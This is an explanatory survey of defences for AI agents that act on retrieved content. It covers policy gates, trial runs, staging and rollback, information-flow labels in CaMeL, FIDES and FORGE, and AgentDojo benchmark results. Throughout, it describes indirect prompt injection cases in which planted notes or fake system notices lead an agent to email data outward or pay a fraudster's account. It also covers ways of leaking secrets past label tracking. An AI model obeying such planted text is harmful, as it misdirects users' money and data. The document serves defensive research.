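# Checking, Trial-Running and Undoing the Actions of AI Agents That Rely on Retrieved Content

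## How retrieved text becomes an action, and where the action can be checked

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it act on someone's behalf, for example by searching a mailbox, querying a database, sending a message or making a payment. Much of what an agent does depends on text it looks up while working, some of it written by strangers. If a chatbot reads a false document and gives a false answer, a person can disregard it, but an agent that reads the same document may pay the wrong company before anyone looks. Some defences try to keep bad text away from the model or train the model to resist it. Others apply once the agent has chosen an action, when software or a person can still check it, try it out, hold it back or reverse it.

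### From a request to a side effect

A language model only produces text. An application turns it into an agent by running it in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes roughly as follows. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, with the arguments each tool takes. The model replies with either an ordinary answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments (for example, the payment tool with an amount and an account number). The application runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. Because the application runs the tools and the model doesn't, the application can check each call first and refuse to run it.

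Some tools only fetch text. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), describes the standard design for searching documents. Software converts the query and every stored document into vectors (lists of numbers that represent their content), scores how close each document is to the query, and passes the few closest to the model. The score measures only similarity, so it doesn't show whether a document is true or who wrote it. "Retrieved content" here means any text that reaches the agent this way or from a web page, a mailbox, a tool result or stored memory, as opposed to the user's own request.

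Other tools have side effects, which are changes outside the agent such as a payment, a sent message, a deleted file or an altered record. *AgentSentry* (2026) distinguishes two effects that a tool call can have. It can add text to the agent's working context, and it can alter the outside world, such as an inbox or a bank's ledger. An application can discard a bad context and start again, but it may not be able to recover money that the agent has sent.

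Retrieved text can steer an agent's choice of tool call. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for this in *Not what you've signed up for*. An attacker plants instructions in content that an agent is likely to retrieve, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on applications they built themselves. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to a missing separation of privileges. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of tools are all in one stream of text, and the labels between them are also text, so a planted passage can imitate a trusted one.

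### One invoice and two attacks

Suppose a bookkeeper tells an agent to pay a supplier's invoice for £4,200. The agent searches the firm's records and retrieves three documents: the invoice, the contract with the supplier, and a note that an attacker has planted, perhaps by emailing it to a shared mailbox. Without the note, the agent would read the account number from the invoice and propose a payment call, the application would run the call, and the bank would move the money.

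In version A, the note contains an instruction to email the firm's supplier list to an outside address. An agent that follows it proposes a tool call that isn't part of the task.

In version B, the note contains a false claim that the supplier has changed banks, along with a new account number. The agent then proposes the call that the bookkeeper wanted, a £4,200 payment to the supplier, with only the account number changed.

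The literature has several names for this difference. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes injections aimed at an agent's control flow, which give it a different task, from injections aimed at its data flow, which keep the task but replace its contents. Wang and colleagues call the two action switching and parameter manipulation, and give a fraudulent account number as an example of the latter. Tran and colleagues treat planted instructions and misleading evidence as separate categories, and by that stricter usage only version A is an injection. Real attacks can blur the line. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a user who asks an agent to read an invoice and pay the exact amount listed. The file reader returns a fake system notice that exact amounts are blocked, and the agent uses the right tool but pays the attacker's figure of 9,999. This case is hard to classify because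 the notice looks partly like a fact and partly like an order.

Version B is harder to stop. In version A, the attack is visible in the tool call because the bookkeeper never asked for an email, and a crude rule such as "no mail to outside addresses during a payment task" would block it. No comparable rule exists for the account number in version B. The bookkeeper did not type the number and probably does not know it, so even a legitimate payment has to take it from a retrieved record. A check that rejected every argument taken from retrieved content would block legitimate payments too.

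*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states that any checking mechanism has access to only part of what has happened, and cannot reliably distinguish a legitimate history from a harmful one if they look identical in that part. If the supplier really had changed banks and the note were genuine, the resulting call would have the same form as in the attack, a payment of £4,200 to an account number found in a note. Telling the cases apart requires something more, such as provenance (a record of which source the number came from), a trusted register of suppliers to compare it with, or a telephone call. The same problem arises outside accounting, for instance when an attacker has altered the reference documents that a security agent consults.

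Wang and colleagues found some experimental support for this when they tested a range of defences on tasks in which an agent must act on what it reads. Progent, which checks tool calls against a privilege policy, and Melon, which tests whether a call fits the user's task, cut tool-switching attacks to nearly zero. Neither did significantly better than no defence when the attack altered a call's arguments. The only model tested was GPT-4o-mini, which is small and now old, so the exact rates mean little for current agents. Their explanation does not depend on the model, though, because it is that these defences check whether an action is permitted, and the action in version B is permitted.

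### The four defences in order

Chen and colleagues also sort existing mechanisms by when they intervene, and find a trade-off that applies across the whole subject. An early check can stop an action before it does any damage, but there is little evidence at that point of what the action will do. Waiting provides more evidence but reduces how much damage can still be prevented.

The first check is a policy gate, software outside the model that receives a proposed tool call and decides whether it may run. *LivePI* (2026) describes a gate that can allow the call, block it, or pause it for a person's approval. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026) calls the general approach pre-action review, since the gate judges a fully specified call immediately before its effects occur. The gate sees the tool's name and arguments, and in richer designs also the user's request and the provenance of each argument.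 Because the call has not run, the gate has no result to inspect, but it can still prevent all of the call's effects. Gates that check only the tool's name will miss version B, so newer ones also examine the arguments. *ActGuard* (2026), for example, searches earlier tool results for the passages behind a call's arguments, because an attacker may keep a reasonable tool and change only an address. Stricter gates are more likely to stop legitimate actions, an error called a false block.

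The next step is the shadow run, a trial used to judge the planned action before it can have real effects. Its two forms work quite differently.

- A counterfactual re-run runs the agent again with the request or the retrieved content altered, and compares the actions it proposes. Take away the planted note in version A and the email disappears, so the note caused it. Take away the note in version B and the account number changes. But taking away the invoice would make an honest number disappear too, so dependence on a document is weak evidence of fraud.
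- A trial execution runs the proposed action in an isolated copy of the environment and inspects what changed. In version A an unexpected message turns up in the copy's outbox. In version B the copy shows a £4,200 payment to the supplier, just as intended, unless the check also compares the account with a trusted record.

Practitioners also use "shadow mode" for a third arrangement, log-only mode, in which a gate runs alongside a working agent and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. This is a sensible way to count false blocks before switching a gate on, but it prevents no harm, because a fraudulent payment still goes through even if the gate logs it. Chen and colleagues use a similar term, "shadow state", for changes held back until a check has passed, which is staging. When a product's description includes the word "shadow", it is useful to ask whether the real action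 waits for the result.

The third defence, the choice between commit and rollback, builds on staging. The system holds back changes and outgoing messages until a check decides whether they commit, that is, become permanent or visible to others. This check can examine a whole sequence of steps. Chen and colleagues describe an agent that reads server logs containing a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step is reasonable by itself, and only the sequence shows that the secret may be about to leak. If the check fails, rollback restores the earlier state of files and database records under the system's control. In version A, the system can easily discard the email while it is staged but cannot recall it once it is sent. A completed payment calls for a compensating action such as a refund, which a fraudster is unlikely to give.

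The last defence is an alert to a person, and its value depends almost entirely on timing. Before the commit, the alert is a request for approval, and a refusal prevents the harm. Afterwards, the person can ring the bank, suspend the agent or stop the next payment. In version B, it matters a great deal that the person calls the supplier on a number they already trust, but they may not do so. An approval box that reads "pay £4,200 to the supplier?" describes just what the bookkeeper asked for, and Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead to confirmation fatigue.

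All four are designed for cases where bad text has already got through. The defences in Tran and colleagues' survey instead act on how a system chooses, ranks and uses documents, or trace a bad output back to its source, and none acts on a tool call.

### AgentDojo and its two rates

Many experiments on these defences use the test environment introduced in *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings (an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and 97 user tasks, which are paired with attackers' goals to give 629 attacked cases. The attacker's text is placed where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an email body or on a web page. When the agent has finished, ordinary code checks the state of the simulated world, for example whether an email was sent or money was moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided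 using a language model as judge because an injection might hijack it too. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, which is similar to the invoice example. One attacker's goal in the same setting is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account.

The environment has since grown. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports 949 attacked runs in each sweep over the same 97 tasks. The environment also remains in wide use. For example, *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it.

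Such a test produces two rates. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes, measured both with and without an attack. Neither rate means much alone, since a gate that blocks every action would have an attack success rate of zero. Costa and colleagues gave a basic agent running on GPT-4o a policy that stops consequential actions once untrusted text has entered the agent's context. Successful attacks fell from 152 to none, but with no attacker present, completed banking tasks also fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and completed Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%.

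More recent models are still vulnerable. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) used 27 injection tasks from AgentDojo and found that attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 50.7% of runs without enforcement. Enforcement cut the combined rate for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku from 47.3% to 2.5%. For Grok-4, the rate fell only from 76.8% to 47.3%, apparently because that model's safety review rarely produced a flag that the enforcing software could read. The study used its own attack, aimed at the agent's planning phase, so these figures are not directly comparable with standard AgentDojo scores.

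The scores need some care in any case.

- AgentDojo can count an attack as successful when the agent merely attempted the call and a gate blocked it. In Costa and colleagues' test the built-in checks still recorded 20 successes against the protected basic agent, and on manual inspection none was real.
- Utility under attack can come out too low. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows that in the bill-paying task the injected text overwrites the details of the bill, so that no agent could pay it correctly.
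- The tasks are short. *AgentDyn* (2026) puts the average at three steps.

A more serious limit is that nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks are version A, in which the planted text gives orders. Wang and colleagues complain that its tasks, too, rarely require the agent to act on what it reads. That seems a little harsh, since Costa and colleagues classed 43.8% of the banking tasks as ones where the right calls depend on the data. Debenedetti and colleagues noted that even strict isolation of the agent's planning would fail against an injection that only alters a result, such as a hotel listing written to get the hotel recommended. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo is therefore decent evidence of resistance to planted orders but very little evidence of resistance to false account numbers.

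### Kinds of evidence

Formal models can show that a gate with stated properties will never let a certain kind of action through, or that a certain kind of effect can always be undone. Such a proof covers every attack within its assumptions, but it cannot show that the assumptions hold, for instance that someone has correctly marked which records are trustworthy.

Benchmark experiments measure how often particular attacks succeed against particular models, and how much a defence reduces the number of tasks the agent completes. They provide the most evidence, and their results are the easiest to compare. Their main weakness is that the attacker usually follows a fixed script, while a real attacker can study the defence and adapt.

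System tests run working software with real files, databases and message queues to check whether staging works, whether rollback restores what it should, and how much delay these safeguards add. The researchers usually choose the workloads and faults. Products in use provide approval records, alerts and reports of real incidents, which are the only evidence of how people behave when an agent asks them for permission many times a day. This evidence is also the least controlled, and much of it reaches the public through the companies that sell the products.

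## Formal models of what a gate can guarantee

A proof about a policy gate applies to a real system only if its assumptions hold there. Some assumptions concern ordinary engineering, such as whether every payment passes through the gate. Others concern what information the gate can get about an action and who wrote its rules.

### Three conditions for a sound gate

Security researchers call this kind of gate a reference monitor. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, which presents a gate named FORGE, cites a 1972 US Air Force study for the idea. The gate's rules matter only if three conditions hold.

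Every side effect must pass through the gate before it happens, a requirement researchers call complete mediation. FORGE wraps the functions that several common agent frameworks use to run tools, and the request functions of two Python web libraries. Code that opens a raw network connection bypasses all of these, and FORGE's designers make no claims about such code. In FORGE's test on AgentDojo, the gate also did not cover the agent's final written answer to the user, and every attack that still had an effect worked through that answer.

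The model must also be unable to alter the gate, its policy or its records. FORGE's guarantee does not cover any policy that lets the agent change the policy itself or the gate's running process, so it does not apply to an agent with an unrestricted command line on the machine that hosts its gate. FORGE also verifies the user's credentials inside the policy engine, where the agent's own software cannot forge them.

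Finally, the gate should fail closed, meaning that the action does not run if the gate crashes or lacks the information to decide. This is easy to get wrong. FORGE blocks an action if any rule derives a denial, and otherwise allows it if a rule derives a permission. If no rule derives either, it applies a default chosen by whoever installs it. It also treats any fact missing from its records as false. Suppose the rule is to block emails that depend on untrusted text, and the default is to allow. If the record of that dependence is missing, no rule derives a denial and the email goes out. The designers acknowledge that this can happen when a tool starts several tasks at once and the gate decides before all of them have reported. Under a policy that lists permitted actions and denies the rest, the same gap would usually cause a false block instead.

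### Histories that look the same to the gate

A gate can meet all three conditions and still lack the information it needs. Chen and colleagues formalize this in the paper on their transactional system, Cordon. They model an agent's run as a history *H*, a sequence of events such as observations, tool calls, results and approvals. A mechanism *M* has access only to a projection of the history, π(*H*), such as the name and arguments of the current call. *M* cannot distinguish *H* from another history *H′* when π(*H*) = π(*H′*). If one such history ends in a side effect that violates the user's intent, the agent's authority or the system's policy, and the other ends in a legitimate one, *M* cannot reliably decide whether to allow the effect.

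The decision depends only on the projection, so it has to be the same in both cases. Randomizing it doesn't help. If *M* allows the shared view with probability *p*, it lets the attack through with probability *p* and blocks the honest action with probability 1 − *p*, so its two error rates on this pair add up to one. A more sophisticated classifier with the same inputs can only trade one error for the other, and reducing both requires giving the gate more information.

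Each version of the invoice attack has a legitimate counterpart. For version A, it is a history in which the bookkeeper did ask the agent to email the supplier list to that same address. For version B, it is the genuine change of banks described earlier, which differs from the attack only in who owns the account. The gate cannot observe that directly.

| What the gate has access to | Version A and its twin | Version B and its twin |
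|---|---|---|
| Tool name and arguments | Identical | Identical |
| The user's request as well | Different | Identical |
| The source of each argument as well | Different | Identical |
| A trusted register of suppliers' accounts as well | Different | Different, if the register is current |

Provenance still helps in version B by distinguishing a number in an emailed note from one in the signed contract, but it can't distinguish between two notes that arrived by the same route. The second column also depends on the request being specific. If the bookkeeper tells the agent to act on any notes in the mailbox, an emailed supplier list fits the request, and version A becomes as hard as version B.

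### Information-flow labels

Information-flow control gives a gate access to provenance without requiring it to interpret any text. Costa and colleagues describe a three-step method for applying it to agents.

1. Every piece of data gets a label. An integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted. A confidentiality label marks it as public or secret, or lists the people who may read it. In the invoice example the bookkeeper's request is trusted, and a note from the shared mailbox is untrusted.
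2. Data that comes from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels. Trusted text combined with untrusted text is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both. Nobody can tell exactly which parts of its input shaped a language model's output, so the output takes the combined label of everything the model has read.
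3. The gate checks the labels just before a tool call runs. Writing ⊔ for the combination in step 2, a consequential call with label ℓ and arguments labelled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ may run only if ℓ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ is trusted. A message may go out only if all its recipients are among its permitted readers.

The rule about readers limits what the attacker can extract, but it does not prevent prompt injection by itself, since planted text can still determine which action the agent attempts. The integrity rule stops the attacker's choice from taking effect. Once the agent has read the three documents, its context is untrusted, so the gate blocks both the email in version A and the payment in version B. But it also blocks the legitimate payment to the right account.

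Labels have to follow decisions as well as text. If a program pays only when a note says the goods have arrived, the payment depends on the note, even though the payment call contains none of the note's text. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, adds a label for the branch the program is in and combines it with the labels of each step's inputs. Inside a loop over an untrusted list, for example, every step counts as untrusted. Designs differ in how fully they track such decisions, which affects what their designers can prove.

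### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which uses two models. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in restricted Python. A quarantined model reads the untrusted documents but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program, makes the tool calls and stores the quarantined model's answers as labelled variables. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches the quarantined model can therefore change only the value of a variable.

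For the invoice, the program would search the records, get the account number from the quarantined model, and pay £4,200 to that account. Version A fails because the program has no step that sends an email, and the note can't add one. Version B gets past this separation because the note changes only the account number. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) also says that separating the two models protects the order of actions but not necessarily the data that passes between them. To protect that data, CaMeL relies on policies that check the labels of a call's arguments.

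*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls the protected property control-flow integrity. An agent has it if its tool calls always follow a plan fixed by the user's instruction and other trusted information. Untrusted data may select among the plan's existing branches but cannot add new ones. This follows from the architecture, but CaMeL's designers have not proved a full soundness theorem. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that the designers list formalisation as future work, and describes two leaks that a proof would have exposed.

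- A program can set a flag to true in advance and reset it only if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the reset never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret. A later email that depends on the flag then reveals the balance.
- CaMeL's label tracking runs inside an ordinary retry loop that it does not track. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can itself depend on a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

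An attacker would still need the planning model to write a suitable program, so these leaks are probably less alarming in practice than they sound.

According to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, CaMeL also assumes that the request is trusted and the policies are written correctly. The first assumption can easily fail when agents delegate to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three CaMeL agents and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. An instruction planted in the applicant database could not affect the agent that read the database or the agent in charge. But the agent in charge put the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added an email that sent the applicants' details to an outsider.

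The system as a whole lacked control-flow integrity even though each agent had it. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that, under a mild assumption about what agents can be asked to do, this is true of every such hierarchy of two or more agents with a tool that returns untrusted text. Their repair sends untrusted values through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model never reads. On a multi-agent extension of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the repair. The last two rates differ little, so the constructed attack is better evidence of the flaw than the benchmark.

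### FIDES

FIDES, designed by Costa and colleagues, keeps the ordinary agent loop and is meant to keep the context from becoming untrusted. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the current context, the software stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it. If the model needs information about the contents, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no. The type becomes part of the label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes or no while rejecting untrusted free text.

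Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy. If two data stores, *d₁* and *d₂*, differ only in their secrets, and *g* is the combined effect of the steps the agent took, then explicit secrecy requires *g*(*d₁*) and *g*(*d₂*) to have the same public part. In other words, no step copies a secret into public view. The property doesn't cover the choice of steps, so an observer who can see which tools the agent called may still learn something about the secrets. A stronger property, noninterference, would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would essentially forbid writing anything public after reading anything secret.

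The proof treats the model as a deterministic function, excludes side channels such as timing, and takes the labels as given. The threat model assumes that the user's messages, the configuration and the tool descriptions are trustworthy.

For the invoice example, these assumptions matter less than the payment policy FIDES used in the experiments, which checks whether the model chose the payment in a trusted context but ignores the labels of the arguments. It would allow a payment to an account number that came from a planted note and was passed to the payment tool inside a variable. Costa and colleagues report no successful attacks with policies on, but that result is therefore evidence about version A only. FIDES can enforce a stricter rule, and they suggest one for messages that requires a trusted recipient but allows untrusted text in the body. The equivalent rule for payments would stop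 version B, but it would also block every legitimate payment whose account number comes from an untrusted record.

### FORGE

FORGE leaves the agent unchanged and records its run as a graph that links each message, tool call and result to the earlier events that may have influenced it. The policy is a set of rules in Datalog, a logic language from database research. A rule can refer to itself, so the policy can follow influence through any number of steps. For example, an event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event.

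*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* tests two policies for preventing leaks of sensitive data. Under the multi-level policy, which follows the Bell–LaPadula model of 1973, an agent may read only files at or below its own clearance level and write only to recipients at or above that level. The toxic-flow policy allows all reading but blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted input and sensitive data have reached the agent's context.

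The gate guarantees that an action never runs if the policy derives a denial for it. This guarantee requires complete mediation and an accurate graph, but no assumptions about the model. Datalog evaluation always terminates on a finite set of facts, so the gate always reaches a verdict. The guarantee is general because it covers only whether the gate enforces the policy as written, not whether the policy would stop any given attack.

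In the test, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document and email the summary, and the document contained planted instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outsider. With only a warning in its prompt, the agent leaked the plans in all five trials. It leaked them in none of five trials under each of three gated configurations (toxic-flow, and multi-level at two clearances), and it completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials per configuration is very few, since a defence that failed 45% of the time would still prevent the leak in all five about once in twenty. Because the gate's verdicts are deterministic, the result is best read as a check that the rules were connected properly, and it is little evidence of how often a determined attacker would get around them.

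Both policies would stop version A if the supplier list counts as sensitive, but neither would stop version B, because no secret leaves the firm when it pays a fraudster.

### The cost in completed tasks

The designers tested these guarantees on AgentDojo. The figures below are all shares of user tasks completed with no attacker present. The CaMeL figures come from a rerun by Garby and colleagues.

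| Design and model | Tasks | Policy checks off | Policy checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2 | Banking | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL, MiMo-v2.5 | Banking | 70.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | Banking | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| FIDES, o1 | Banking | 78.8% | 56.2% |
| FORGE with FIDES's policy, GPT-4o | All four settings | 83.7% | 33.2% |
| FORGE with its own provenance policy, GPT-4o | All four settings | 83.7% | 62.5% |

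The rows are not a ranking, partly because the CaMeL figures rest on 16 tasks run three times each, with margins of error of more than 20 percentage points either way. Even with its checks off, FIDES completes considerably fewer banking tasks than the undefended GPT-4o agent, which completed nearly all of them. The 33.2% does not measure FIDES as a whole, because FORGE applied FIDES's rules to AgentDojo's standard agent, which does not hide untrusted results in variables.

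FORGE's provenance policy is narrower than FIDES's. It checks whether the user requested the effect and whether the destination comes from an acceptable source, so it can allow a payment even after the agent has read untrusted text. Attack success was about the same under both policies, at 0.9% for the provenance policy and 0.6% for FIDES's, down from 14.1% without the gate. The provenance policy nearly doubled the number of completed tasks with only a slightly higher attack success rate, which is the best reason in these results to check individual arguments instead of the whole context.

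These gates seem to reduce task completion for two separate reasons. First, models handle the unfamiliar machinery badly, for instance by confusing variable names. This loss shrinks as models improve. With its checks on, FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who ran CaMeL with no policies, also found that the loss from their protocol tended to shrink with stronger models. Second, the policy forbids some tasks, so no model can complete them legitimately. CaMeL with its policies on completed 18 of 48 banking runs with both models, and FIDES gained less than four points on banking by moving to o1. Better models will probably not recover much of this second loss, which is concentrated in the tasks most like the invoice, where the agent has to act on what a document says.

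Garby and colleagues also separate the protection provided by CaMeL's two models from that provided by its policies. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attack requires a tool call or file read that would never appear in a program written for the user's task. Writing the program before reading retrieved content defeats these attacks without any labels. Only the other 47 pairings test the policies, so the overall attack rate overstates how effective the label checks are.

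Even the separation can fail when a request is too general. One task is to follow a file's instructions exactly. In two runs with the policies off, the planning model wrote a program with a branch for each tool, which could carry out any instructions in the file, and the attack succeeded. For requests this general, version A becomes as hard as version B.

### Labels spread until nothing is trusted

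Labels get stricter as a run goes on and never relax by themselves. *APPA* (2026), another label-tracking design, proves this for its own labels. Once the agent has read enough, everything it holds is labeled untrusted and secret, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece of data from another. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion".

One response is to label smaller units, as CaMeL and FIDES do with individual variables, so that a bad note need not taint the whole run. *AgentKernel* (2026) examines the same choice for stored memories. Giving every memory from a session the session's worst label misses no tainted memory, but a single web excerpt can then make most of the memory unusable. Labelling each memory separately avoids this, but the system must then work out which sources support which memory. An attacker can write text that obscures those links,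 and the label may then be too lenient.

Another reply is to allow explicit exceptions. Endorsement lets a program treat a chosen piece of untrusted data as trusted for a stated purpose, and declassification similarly lets it release a chosen secret. Garby and colleagues built an agent around endorsement. They proved noninterference for every program in its language, including programs that the model writes at run time, and checked the proofs by machine. With endorsement available, the agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with its policies on, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The full guarantee holds only for plans that contain no endorsement, and the planning model decides when to endorse. But it decides before it has read anything untrusted, and endorsing data as trusted does not weaken the protection of secrets.

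FIDES's restricted answers are a milder exception, since a yes or no carries only one bit from the attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes graded labels that measure how much information each source has contributed. Both approaches assume that a little untrusted information can do only a little harm. That is reasonable for planted instructions, which take sentences to write, but much less so for payments, where an account number is a few digits long and a single false "yes" when asked whether the goods have arrived could release £4,200.

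### Someone has to write the policy

None of the proofs shows that the policy is right. FORGE will permit an unsafe action if its policy does. Wang and colleagues count writing policies in advance as a drawback of defences that rely on user-specified policies, because it undoes part of the automation that agents are meant to provide. They class information-flow control separately, but CaMeL and FIDES also need someone to write the policies that their gates check.

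FORGE can use a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog. The translation is not guaranteed to be correct, so FORGE checks that every requirement has a rule and that every rule has a requirement behind it. Datalog also allows a search for contradictory or redundant rules before deployment. FORGE does not let a model write a new policy for each task, because an error there would be in the part of the system that everything else relies on.

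Costa and colleagues' results suggest that the burden can be fairly light, since three generic policies covered all 27 tools listed for their experiments. *APPA* lets an organisation describe its tools gradually, but the guarantees cover only what has been described.

Labels are harder to get right than rules. AgentDojo has no labels, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks targeted it. This gives a clear baseline, but it makes the labels correct for these attacks by construction. A firm does not know in advance which of its records an attacker will reach. Costa and colleagues suggest inferring some labels from evidence such as authenticated sender addresses, or upgrading a document's label after a classifier has checked it for injections. They warn that relying too much on classifiers would weaken the guarantee.

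### A false value from an approved source

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. If an attacker has altered the supplier register, the false account number has a trusted label and passes every check described here. Refining the labels cannot prevent this, by the argument from indistinguishable histories, because the unaltered and altered registers have the same label.

The designers mostly reply that this is outside their scope. Both attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent were of this kind. The user asked the agent to read a file and pay as the file instructed, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The file was labelled untrusted, but the plan endorsed it because the agent could not do the task otherwise. Without the endorsement, the gate blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked an unaltered file. CaMeL's designers met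 the same case in their evaluation and placed it outside their threat model. Garby and colleagues conclude that it is a limit of information-flow control in general.

That seems right, but it is a serious limit for the bookkeeper, whose whole job is to follow payment instructions in documents. The gate can still require account numbers to come only from the register, which replaces the need to trust every document in the mailbox with the need to protect one list and confirm changes to it by telephone.

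## Formal models of which actions can be undone

If a false account number gets past the gate, the bookkeeper can only try to get the money back. Database researchers studied a related problem in the 1980s, how to reverse long jobs that had failed partway through. Several recent designs for AI agents build on their solution.

### Sagas and compensating actions

An ordinary database transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. A long transaction holds database resources until it finishes, which delays shorter ones. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones and letting other work run in between. The database guarantees that it will either complete every step or run compensating transactions to amend the partial job. Garcia-Molina and Salem wanted to make databases faster and did not consider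 attackers.

*ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) formalizes sagas. Each step can commit before the whole saga does, and the saga's rules are written as dependencies between events such as beginning, committing and aborting. A begin-on-commit dependency prevents one transaction from starting until another has committed. This suits a compensating transaction, which has nothing to compensate for until the original step has committed. A force-commit-on-abort dependency requires one transaction to commit if another aborts, so compensation has to succeed once the saga has aborted. This is reasonable inside a database, where one system controls both transactions, but much less so for a bank transfer.

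The invoice job could be a saga of three steps, each with a compensating action:

1. T₁ reserves £4,200 in the firm's ledger. C₁ releases the reservation.
2. T₂ pays the supplier. C₂ requests a refund.
3. T₃ marks the invoice as paid. C₃ marks it as unpaid.

Suppose T₃ fails because the ledger finds that the account doesn't match the supplier register. T₃ is an ordinary transaction, so its failure leaves no changes behind. The system then compensates the completed steps in reverse order, C₂ followed by C₁. If it ran C₁ first, the ledger would show £4,200 as available before the money had come back. C₂ asks the recipient for a refund. If the recipient is honest, this probably works and the firm ends up roughly where it started. In version B, the recipient is a fraudster, who is unlikely to return the money.

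arc42's *Saga Pattern*, a guide for software architects, points out that even successful compensation leaves behind audit records and the effects of any intermediate state that someone has already observed. For example, another agent may have turned down a different payment for lack of funds while T₁'s reservation was in place.

arc42 uses the term "pivot" for a step after which the saga can only go forward. The payment is the natural pivot here, so the sensible order is to reserve the money, compare the account with the register, and pay last. A mismatch then costs nothing except releasing the reservation. But this amounts to putting a gate in front of the payment.

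A saga also needs a failure to trigger compensation. Without the comparison in T₃, every step in version B succeeds, and so does the email in version A. No compensation runs until somebody notices the fraud.

### GoEx

In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for building language-model agents around undo. They argue that people often find it easier to judge an action's result than the code or tool call that would produce it. Their software, also called GoEx, therefore runs the action first and lets the user keep or reverse the result. They accept that this doesn't suit every task. For example, tasting a cake is probably better than checking its recipe, but for an audit report, checking the process might be better. Their argument also fits Version B badly, because a £4,200 payment looks correct until the real supplier complains.

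GoEx has two ways of undoing an action:

- With reversal, it runs the action immediately and relies on a second operation, usually written by the language model, to reverse it. Other users can keep working in the database meanwhile, but the model may get the reversal wrong.
- With versioning, it keeps earlier versions of files, or holds a database transaction open until the user confirms it. This guarantees the undo at a higher cost in performance. The open transaction is really a form of staging.

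GoEx can test a reversal by running the action and its reversal in an isolated container, then checking that the original state has returned. Copying a whole database would take a lot of computing resources, so the language model writes a minimal imitation based on the database's structure. The test is only as reliable as this imitation, which may leave out some of the real database's behavior, such as emailing customers whenever a record changes.

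For calls to outside services, GoEx keeps a table of actions and their reversals and records which reversals worked. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model to be wrong at most once. One error is tolerable for a chat message, but a single wrong payment can cause the entire loss. A reversal that worked once may also fail with different arguments. In Patil and colleagues' example, a function that deletes Slack messages reverses a sent message only if it deletes the right number of messages. Developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to calls they know to be reversible.

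When an action can't be undone, GoEx relies on what Patil and colleagues call damage confinement, which limits what the agent can reach. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not give the agent access to their bank. GoEx looks for the name of a service in the user's request and provides only that service's credentials. In version A, this could withhold access to email, since the bookkeeper asked only for a payment. It doesn't help in version B, where the agent needs the bank credentials to do its job. A spending limit or a list of approved payees would confine the damage better, but both are gate rules.

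### The agent's beliefs and the state of the world

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) considers users who change their minds while an agent is working. The paper represents the agent's state at time *t* as a pair, (*Eₜ*, *Wₜ*), where *E* is the agent's context and *W* is the set of changes its actions have made outside the agent. Software can always restore an earlier *E*, but whether it can restore an earlier *W* depends on the actions taken, which the paper sorts into four classes.

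| Class | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent (I) | Leaves the outside world unchanged | Reading a file |
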